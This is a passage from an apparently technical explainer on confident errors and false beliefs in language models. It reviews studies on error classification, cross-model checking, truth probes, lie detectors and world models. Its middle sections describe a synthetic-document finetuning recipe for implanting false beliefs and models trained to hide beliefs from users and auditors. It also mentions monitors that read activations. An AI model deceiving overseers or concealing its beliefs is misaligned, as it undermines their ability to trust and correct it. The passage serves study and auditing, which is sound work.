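A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into four groups, according to whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its wrong answer.

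To test for knowledge, they asked the model each question six times. They counted it as knowing the answer if it was right every time and as not knowing if it was wrong every time, and they excluded the few questions with mixed results. This test is much stricter than the rewording test, where one right answer is enough.

They then changed the text that came before the questions the model knew. Some versions just told it to be accurate. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, which matched the answer key. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". Across the prompts, the three models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they knew.

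Six right answers might still be a poor test of knowledge, so Simhi and colleagues checked the test by steering the models, which means changing their activations while they answer. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right answers, then added the difference to the model's activations to push it towards answering correctly. Steering adds no new facts, so it should mainly help when the model already has the answer.

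On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of the others. This gap supports the classification. The 5–7% may be lucky guesses, or facts that the model had learned but never produced in six attempts. Most errors of both kinds remained uncorrected, so failing to steer a model to the right answer is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

The team measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

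That range is a share of the errors a model makes on questions it knows the answers to, not of all its answers or all its errors. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions and, after a change of prompt, gets 100 of them wrong. It would be certain of 9 to 43 of those 100 wrong answers.

The same errors came up under different prompts more often than chance would predict, so they do not look like random noise. An earlier paper from the group, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found similar errors with a prompt in the voice of a child asking for help with a school project.

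Training a model to follow instructions also seems to make its confidence less informative. About 20% of errors from the base version of Mistral had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of errors from the instruction-trained version had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain did well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors. Probes that read the model's activations were more consistent. Simhi and colleagues then trained a probe on examples in which they had raised the proportion of confident errors to 65%. This probe beat existing methods on those errors by 1–5%, a small gain for a detector built for the purpose. The team induced all the errors through its choice of prompts, so ordinary users may run into different ones.

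### Signals inside the model

Kim and colleagues found a similar advantage for internal signals when they compared uncertainty measures based on the model's stated confidence, the agreement among its answers, and its activations. Measures based on stated confidence were the worst at detecting persistent errors, which by definition come with no stated doubt. Methods that used activations were the best at detecting persistent errors, and detected them better than recoverable ones.

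This comparison is based on only a handful of methods, and some use more than one type of signal. The result is a reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't show that any internal measure will work.

Some internal measures have the same weakness as semantic entropy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers and measured how widely the model's activations varied across them. On three older models, this separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than semantic entropy did. On Llama 2 7B, for example, it averaged 76.4%, compared with 75.9% for semantic entropy, where chance is 50%. If a model repeats the same false answer ten times, its activations will probably be similar each time. Wang and colleagues note that a model with systematically wrong or outdated knowledge can hallucinate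 with low uncertainty.

A trained probe can pick up patterns unrelated to how much the answers vary. But it needs training examples already marked right or wrong, and it may do worse on new kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple probe they used for comparison lost accuracy when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another.

### Looking the answer up

A stable false belief is easier to catch with a source outside the model. Kim and colleagues found that only methods using external knowledge corrected persistent errors at a rate well above zero, and even those corrected only about 20%. The researchers suggest that it matters whether the added information contains the fact the model lacks. These methods also use external knowledge for every type of error, including those that a simple rewording might fix.

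The 20% covers only three methods, which bring in knowledge in different ways, so it doesn't estimate how well a person with an encyclopedia would do. One of the methods, DRAG, is designed to pass knowledge from a large model to a small one, so its source could also contain a model's errors.

Developers often use retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. This can fill gaps in the model's knowledge, but it can also replace a true belief with a false one. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three models questions with no passage, an accurate passage, or a passage that another model had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods. They sampled 15 answers each time.

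The models answered many questions correctly in nearly all 15 attempts when given accurate passages, but were often wrong in nearly all 15 when given false ones. A model's uncertainty could stay low after a false passage changed its answer to a question it had mostly answered correctly without help. Semantic entropy would have been of little use here, because it is zero when a model copies the same false sentence 15 times.

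The timing of the lookup therefore matters. If a program gives the model a document before it answers, checking the answer against that document would only show that the model had copied correctly. An external check needs a source that the model hasn't read, or at least one with a different origin. For a date, that could be the original record instead of another website that repeats the claim.

### Asking a second model

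A second language model is cheaper than a reviewer and easier to automate, and it doesn't need to write its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model is given the question and the first model's answer, and a program calculates how improbable each token of the answer is under the second model. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty for 12 of 15 pairs of models.

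A second model can also catch errors that the first one repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examines the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself. Even among these, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

The method fails when both models have the same false belief, which happens often. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% by chance). The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different companies.

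*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of 15 models, found even more overlap in their errors. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which is lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a model that is wrong has only a few wrong answers to choose from. Programming gives some evidence from open-ended answers. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines errors in Rust code, including references to modules (units of code) that don't exist. It reports that 55% of these module errors came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented items.

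Common associations between words may explain some shared errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a model that was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" is much more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, so another model trained on similar text could easily make the same mistake.

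### Would a more different model help?

An obvious remedy is to choose a second model from a different company or family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this by having pairs of open models judge whether fixed claims were true. For 13% of the false claims, both models in a pair judged the claim true. Using probes on the models' activations instead of their written answers lowered the figure to 9%, because each probe was more accurate individually. The probes' errors were just as correlated as those in the written answers.

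How often two models accept the same false claim depends on their error rates and on the correlation between their errors:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for one type of probe within a model family, both models would accept the same 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.26, the average across families, that share would be 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% would lower the share to 6.8%. In this example, using somewhat better models helps more than using less similar ones.

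The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. With that type of probe, the shared error rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the rate was slightly higher across families.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models about pairs of claims where exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. A stable false belief would often produce this pattern of answers.

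Models share some types of error more than others. When Simhi and colleagues compared models on questions that both could answer, the models mostly got different ones wrong, with similarity scores of 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second model may therefore be good at catching errors on facts that both models know, but much less useful against misconceptions that both learned from similar text.

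### When the answer key is wrong

All these error counts depend on an answer key, which may be wrong or out of date. The grading may also reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 answers that their exact-match rule had marked wrong and found that one was essentially correct. The questions can be flawed too. *Rethinking Hallucinations* points out that several questions in Med-HALT, a medical question set, rely on images the model never receives.

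Mistakes in the answer key matter most for persistent errors. If the key is wrong and the model has learned the right answer, the model will give it under every wording with no sign of doubt, and the rewording test will label that answer a persistent error. Suppose a model makes 500 apparent errors and 20 of them (4%) look persistent. Ten such mistakes in the key would account for half of those 20.

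Researchers could look for these cases by checking the answer key against the original source wherever several strong models consistently give the same "wrong" answer. Their agreement alone doesn't show that the key is wrong, because they might share a misconception.

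## Implanted false facts: what a truth probe reads

Training a false belief into a model is a good way to test truth probes, the classifiers that sort statements by whether a model represents them as true. Researchers then know which belief is false, which true belief it replaced and when the model learned it, and they can compare the model with a copy that didn't get this training. When a model gets a trivia question wrong, they have to work out whether it holds a false belief or is guessing.

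Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran this test on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In their main example, they taught the model that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C).

### Writing a belief into a model

The most successful method was synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model further on machine-written documents that treat the false fact as true. It has three steps:

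1. Describe, over several paragraphs, a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then write and revise many documents of each type.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts, and train the model to predict the text.

The web texts and a tag at the start of each synthetic document keep the model from bringing up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations. The long description keeps the documents consistent. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of the year might change, and the documents should agree on whether it does.

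The researchers compared this method with two others. The first used a system prompt, standing instructions placed before the conversation, to argue for the false fact. They had another model write 20 of these prompts and used the most convincing one. The second method directly edited the parts of the network that link a subject to a fact, such as cake baking to 350°F.

They chose facts of four grades of plausibility:

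| Grade | Example of an implanted falsehood | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
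| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

### How far the false temperature spread

A model might repeat "450°F" when asked but not use it in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth", or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They tested whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, whether it keeps the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for true statements.

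For the first part, they gave the model tasks that never mentioned the fact. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, which would show what temperature the model's code treated as normal. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which depend on how hot the ovens run, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because an oven's working temperature affects how long it lasts. Claude 4 Sonnet classified each response as fitting the false fact or the true one. The team left out ambiguous responses, so the results cover only those that clearly fitted one or the other.

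Across 24 facts, models trained on synthetic documents generally used the falsehoods in all these kinds of tasks, though less so in practical tasks when the falsehood was egregious. The inverse-cube law even changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Persuasive prompts worked about as well. Direct edits worked poorly, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

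The post-cutoff events are a weak test of implantation, because the model often favoured the false version even before implantation. The team had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so it was already plausible that they had not happened.

False beliefs implanted by training on documents held up better under pressure than those implanted by prompting. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This barely weakened the beliefs implanted with documents but substantially weakened the prompted ones. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing against the false fact. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while models trained on documents usually kept asserting it, and some argued for it by citing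 details from the invented world.

Implanted facts that were egregiously false were more fragile. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when researchers asked what was wrong with a passage stating it. An auditor who used only one of these tests would have recorded either a firm false belief or none, depending on the test.

To test whether more reasoning would weaken belief in implanted facts, the team implanted six false ones in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They asked for up to 30 steps of reasoning, told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forced it to write a set number of tokens. Every version included an instruction to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. None of this consistently reduced belief in the false facts. In one transcript, Qwen acknowledged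 that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on the false figure of 450°F. The model rarely changed a position it had stated early in its reasoning.

The longest reasoning in these tests was about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, after which Qwen repeated itself. Newer models can reason productively for much longer, so they might detect more contradictions. But Slocum and colleagues found that implanting beliefs tended to work better in larger models.

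### Training a truth probe

A model can act on a claim without representing it as true, so the researchers also examined the activations. They trained a truth probe on 200 true and false multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. For each one, they recorded the activations at the final token in layer 35, a little before the middle of the network. They then fitted a logistic regression, the simple kind of classifier described earlier:

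P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The trained probe also worked on other sets of simple statements.

To test an implanted fact, the team took questions with one true option and one implanted option, and turned each question into two statements. For cakes, the true statement would give the usual baking temperature as 350°F and the implanted one as 450°F. The implant counted as successful only if the probe classed the false statement as true and the true one as false, so classing both as true was not enough.

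For most facts implanted with documents, the probe did reverse both. The exceptions tended to be the most egregious falsehoods. The probe was trained on statements whose labels matched the real world, but its only input is the model's activations. On ordinary general knowledge, what is true and what the model represents as true usually match. Implanting a false fact makes them differ, and the probe's output then matches what the model represents as true.

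Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and similar methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) Implanting a fact offers some protection, because researchers can run the same test before and after the training. If the reading changes, a quirk that was always in the network cannot explain the change.

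The results for prompted models are harder to interpret. The probe also classed most false claims introduced by prompting as true, but the models often dropped those claims when challenged. The probe can therefore class a claim as true even when the model accepts it only for the length of a conversation.

### A probe trained to catch the implants

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test, because the ordinary probe had not been trained on any implanted falsehoods. A probe trained on some of them might detect a trace that distinguishes them from real knowledge.

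The team implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. Each of the 60 facts was a topic with its own set of true and false statements. They trained a probe on 59 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. To do well, the probe had to find a single pattern that marked implanted falsehoods as false and still marked real knowledge as true.

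This adversarial probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of the post-cutoff ones and three of the five plausible events from before the cutoff. The post-cutoff falsehoods contradicted nothing in the model's training data, which may be why the probe couldn't distinguish them from true facts. An agent's beliefs about recent changes, such as a supplier's new bank account, also tend to contradict nothing there, so a probe may miss errors in them too.

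The probe was also trained on other falsehoods implanted in the same model in the same way and labelled as false. Someone looking for unknown errors would not have such examples. Simhi and colleagues' probe for confident errors on trivia questions also needed labelled errors.

The probe may have succeeded even where the model believed the implanted fact, because activations can differ for reasons unrelated to doubt. They might carry traces of the style of the synthetic documents, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web text does. Similarly, people can remember that they read something in a sensational magazine article and still believe it.

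The researchers tried to rule this out by including the implanted true facts. If the probe had detected only that a fact came from synthetic documents, it would have marked the true facts as false too. The control does not remove every difference, because documents that argue for a falsehood may use words like "surprisingly" more often than documents that report a truth.

They found some support for this worry when they broke an adversarial probe down into more interpretable parts. Besides the expected signals for true and false, the probe responded to how conventional a statement seemed, and it gave lower scores to hypothetical scenarios. A model can represent a claim as unusual without representing it as false.

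The probe's failures are also limited evidence, because the test looked for one linear pattern in one layer of a small model. A more complex classifier might have separated the facts that this probe missed.

### Lies and sincere mistakes

A lie, in the sense most of this research uses, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. If a truth probe shows what the model represents as true, it can reveal a mismatch between the model's belief and its statement. It cannot reveal a mismatch between the belief and the world. The cake example gives four cases for a probe that works perfectly:

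| Model represents as true | Model states | What the probe shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350°F | 350°F | Statement matches belief | A correct answer |
| 350°F | 450°F | Statement contradicts belief | A lie |
| 450°F | 450°F | Statement matches belief | A sincere mistake |
| 450°F | 350°F | Statement contradicts belief | A lie that happens to be true |

A truth probe gives the same reading for a sincere mistake as for a correct answer. If Gemini's agent did believe that Gupta's new folder existed, a perfect truth probe would have rated "the folder exists" as true, and anyone relying on it would have let the moves go ahead.

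A probe can still help with confident errors in two situations. If a model states a falsehood that it represents as false, perhaps because its training rewarded a confident tone, the probe may expose the mismatch. If someone already suspects that the model represents a particular falsehood as true, the probe gives some evidence of whether it does.

Studies of lie detection often exclude sincere mistakes by design. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) likewise dropped questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong. This is the right choice for studying lies, because researchers need evidence that the model knows the truth. But even a perfect score in these studies would not show how well a probe finds false beliefs.

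### What probes track during role-play

The table above assumes that a probe tracks the model's beliefs. Role-play tests that assumption, because a model playing a flat-earther will generate claims that it denies when it isn't role-playing.

Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models that played 15 such characters, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist, or answered as a normal assistant. They then checked whether earlier probes could tell the true answers from the false ones.

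Most could, as long as each answer stayed with the prompt that produced it. But every false answer then came with a character prompt and every true one with an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The team removed this clue by placing both answers after the character prompt. They also wrote questions that set truth against some other property. In the likelihood test, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more probable than a correct one. In the compliance test, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

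The table shows results for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the probe always ranked true answers above false ones, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always ranked them the wrong way round.

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Original prompts | Both answers after the character prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
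| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| The first set, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the team's own probe. Its training data included cases in which the model was told to give the wrong answer, so an obedient answer was not always a true one. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are expected, since the researchers designed it to pass them. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more informative, because it was not trained on them.

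These results raise a doubt about whether the probe's readings on implanted facts reflect belief or only probability. Training a model on 40,000 documents that support 450°F makes "450°F" more probable as well as more believed, and a persuasive prompt does the same. A probe that tracked only probability would have reversed its readings in both cases. The probe in the first row of the table is closest in design to the one Slocum and colleagues used. It passed the likelihood test, so probability is probably not the whole explanation. Running the redesigned probe on models with implanted facts would be a better check.

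Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured how far role-play moved a truth probe's scores. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and used the probe to score false statements those figures would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

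Prompts made Llama 3.3 70B fully adopt the characters but hardly changed what it represented as true. Training it on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05. The model defended those beliefs only 14% of the time when challenged.

This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a prompt could reverse a probe's readings. The results may differ because of what the prompts said. A long, convincing case that cakes bake at 450°F is evidence about cakes, while an instruction to play Darwin provides none about the aether. The measures also differed, since one paper counted reversals between two options and the other measured how far scores moved.

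Deeper training had more effect. When the researchers trained Llama on a written account of a character's worldview and on its own reflections in character, the probe scores rose by 0.12 and the model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. In that test, probe scores for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. The first model defended its claims slightly more often, yet its probe scores rose less than half as much. The two cases used different statements, but the gap is a reason not to treat probe readings and behavioural tests as interchangeable.

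Plausibility may also affect the scores. After training on the 300 answers, the historical falsehoods scored 0.43 on average. Training had added only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. Perhaps the model represents claims as partly true if many people once sincerely wrote them, or perhaps the probe partly tracks how familiar a claim is. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

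### Lies that a model learned in training

Prompted lies are easy to study because the researcher can remove the prompt and ask again, but a model that learned to lie during training has no honest version to question. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to say so as a reflex with no belief behind it. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide certain behaviours, typically for auditing experiments, and found little evidence that most of those models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

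They trained 13 models of their own and looked for the hidden belief in the written reasoning that precedes each answer. One model believes that the user is a woman. If the user asks about this directly, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then says it has no information about the user's gender. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses the feminine form "allée". The belief therefore also affects its answers to requests other than the questions it learned to evade.

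The researchers then compared lie detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. Two activation probes and a classifier based on token probabilities had median scores of 81–85% on prompted lies, but their scores fell to 50–65% on the trained liars.

Part of the drop came from the threshold for calling something a lie, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. One probe scored 52%, close to chance, but still ranked lies above honest answers about 75% of the time, so applying the threshold lost most of the probe's useful information. Setting a better threshold would require a supply of the model's known lies, which nobody would have in practice.

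A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 82%. However, the team had selected the trained models because their reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this method an advantage. This bias is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says already requires some way of detecting lies that works. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might help in a broader audit but cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

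Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason to put more work into monitors that read activations directly.

### Turning activations into text

A truth probe can rate only the statements that someone thinks to give it. Nobody would test "cakes bake at 450°F" without already suspecting that the model has the temperature wrong. Newer tools describe the activations in ordinary language, so the reader does not have to guess the belief first.

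Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a set of activations into a short text. The second sees only that text and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for making the squared difference between the original activations h and the reconstruction ĥ as small as possible. The researchers report success as

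1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The team keeps it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising large departures from that starting point. To check whether the text describes something the model uses, they looked at a moment when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme and the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

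The tool has helped find what looks like a false state belief. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. A truth probe could have tested for that belief only if someone had already thought to check for it.

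The descriptions can also be wrong. If a passage concerns a royal dynasty, for example, the tool may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They can check claims about the text the model has read, but have no direct way to check claims about what it believes. If the description of an invoice agent's activations gave an old account number, the error could come from the agent's beliefs or from the tool.

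Anthropic used the tool in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. In their case studies, the researchers backed up the descriptions with other methods, such as inspecting the training data. A description like the one about the Russian speaker is a lead that someone still has to confirm from the conversation, the training data or another outside source.

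## The Manhattan taxi model: illegal turns despite an accurate map

A truth probe rates one statement at a time. A street map is a general belief made up of thousands of connected facts, and an agent that uses one also needs a state belief about its location on the map. If a taxi tries an impossible turn, either belief could be wrong.

Two teams have studied this problem in the same small language model, which learned to write driving directions for Manhattan. In 2024, the first team concluded from the model's routes that its map was incoherent. The second team examined the model's activations in 2026 and found that the map was accurate and that the model usually made illegal turns because it had lost track of its position. The second team's findings apply only to the model trained on random routes. Two sister models trained on shortest routes appear to have much worse internal maps.

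### Learning a city from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, started from records of taxi rides in New York. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and wrote each ride as a line of text with a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". The models learned to predict the next move and never saw a map. The team made three training sets:

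- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million rides that take the shortest route between a real pickup and drop-off point.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million rides that take the shortest route after simulated traffic has made some streets slower.
- **Random walks:** 91 million rides that wander at random, with the place where they happen to end as the destination.

The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch on each set. The best model trained on shortest paths had 89 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the best models trained on the other two sets each had 1.5 billion.

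By the usual measures, all three models had learned the city's street map. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, they produced valid routes 96–99% of the time, and the shortest-path model found the shortest route in 97% of cases. Nearly 100% of the models' top choices for the next move were legal, meaning a street led that way. A simple probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the models' activations more than 90% of the time.

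### Why legal moves are a weak test

A model can choose legal moves with little information about its situation. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified game of Connect-4, in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the column still has room. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that picks each column with a probability of 1/7, regardless of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up until near the end. It would therefore score almost perfectly on a test of legal moves.

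Legal moves are harder to guess in Manhattan, where an intersection has about two exits on average, out of eight possible directions. But many intersections have the same exits, and a model that confuses two such intersections will still choose a legal move. The mistake may not show until several moves later, so a better test has to check more than the next move.

### Compression and distinction

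Vafa and colleagues proposed two such tests, based on the idea that a place on a map determines which routes can follow from it. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same final destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both, because the taxi is in the same situation. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model correctly identifies the continuations that are possible from one but not the other.

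To define the scores, let q be a state, meaning a current intersection and a destination. Let L(q) be the set of legal continuations from q, and let Lₘ(s) be the set of continuations the model accepts after a route s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in the continuation a probability above 0.01.

Now take two routes, s₁ and s₂, that lead to states q₁ and q₂. The true boundary B is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. The model's boundary Bₘ is the set of shortest continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. The distinction scores are

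precision = |Bₘ ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Bₘ|

recall = |B ∩ (Lₘ(s₁) \ Lₘ(s₂))| / |B|

where the vertical bars count the members of a set and the backslash means "but not in". Suppose ten continuations truly separate two states, and the model draws eight distinctions, of which six are real. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.6.

For compression, q₁ and q₂ are the same state, so the true boundary is empty. A pair of routes passes if the model's boundary is empty too, and the score is the share of pairs that pass. The full boundary is too large to compute, so the team sampled 30 continuations after the first route and failed the pair if the model rejected any move in them after the second.

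A model needs to do well on both tests. The Connect-4 guesser would pass every compression test, because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall would be 0. The taxi models scored as follows:

| Training set | Legal next move | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
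| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model could tell different situations apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same situation differently. Its compression score was 100% when the test covered only the next move, so these disagreements appeared only in longer continuations.

The size of this failure depends partly on the threshold for accepting a move. When the team lowered the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 in a smaller run, the random-walk model's compression score rose from 0.46 to 0.79, and both its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or higher. The two shortest-path models did poorly at every threshold. So even in the original results, the random-walk model failed much less clearly than the other two.

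### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and a program traced each route on the real map. When a route included a move that no real street allowed, the program added a new street, chosen so that as many of the following moves as possible would fit.

The map drawn from the random-walk model's routes looked little like Manhattan. It had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

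A model with a perfect map might produce such a drawing if it occasionally wrote down the wrong move. To test this, the researchers took valid routes and randomly changed one move in some of them, matching the number of routes the model had got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional wrong moves could not explain the strange streets. But the test did not cover a model that loses track of its location. After such an error, the model's next moves might be valid from somewhere else in Manhattan, and the program would have to invent a street to connect the two places.

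### Detours

The team then tested whether the models could recover from a detour. As a model wrote a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its move with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. In the random version, they chose the replacement at random. In the adversarial version, they used the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

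| Training set | No detours | Random, 1% of moves | Random, 10% | Random, 75% | Adversarial, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Replacing one move in a hundred with a detour made about a third of the shortest-path model's routes fail. The random-walk model's performance hardly dropped until detours replaced most of its moves.

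Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models' maps were incoherent and that this made the models fragile. They described all three models as "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

Similar gaps appeared in other models. Of two models trained on the board game Othello, the one that learned from synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and the one that learned from championship games scored 0.00, although they had scored about equally on older tests. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about how three people were seated, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often judged a further clue differently depending on which set it had been given.

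### Reading the map inside the model

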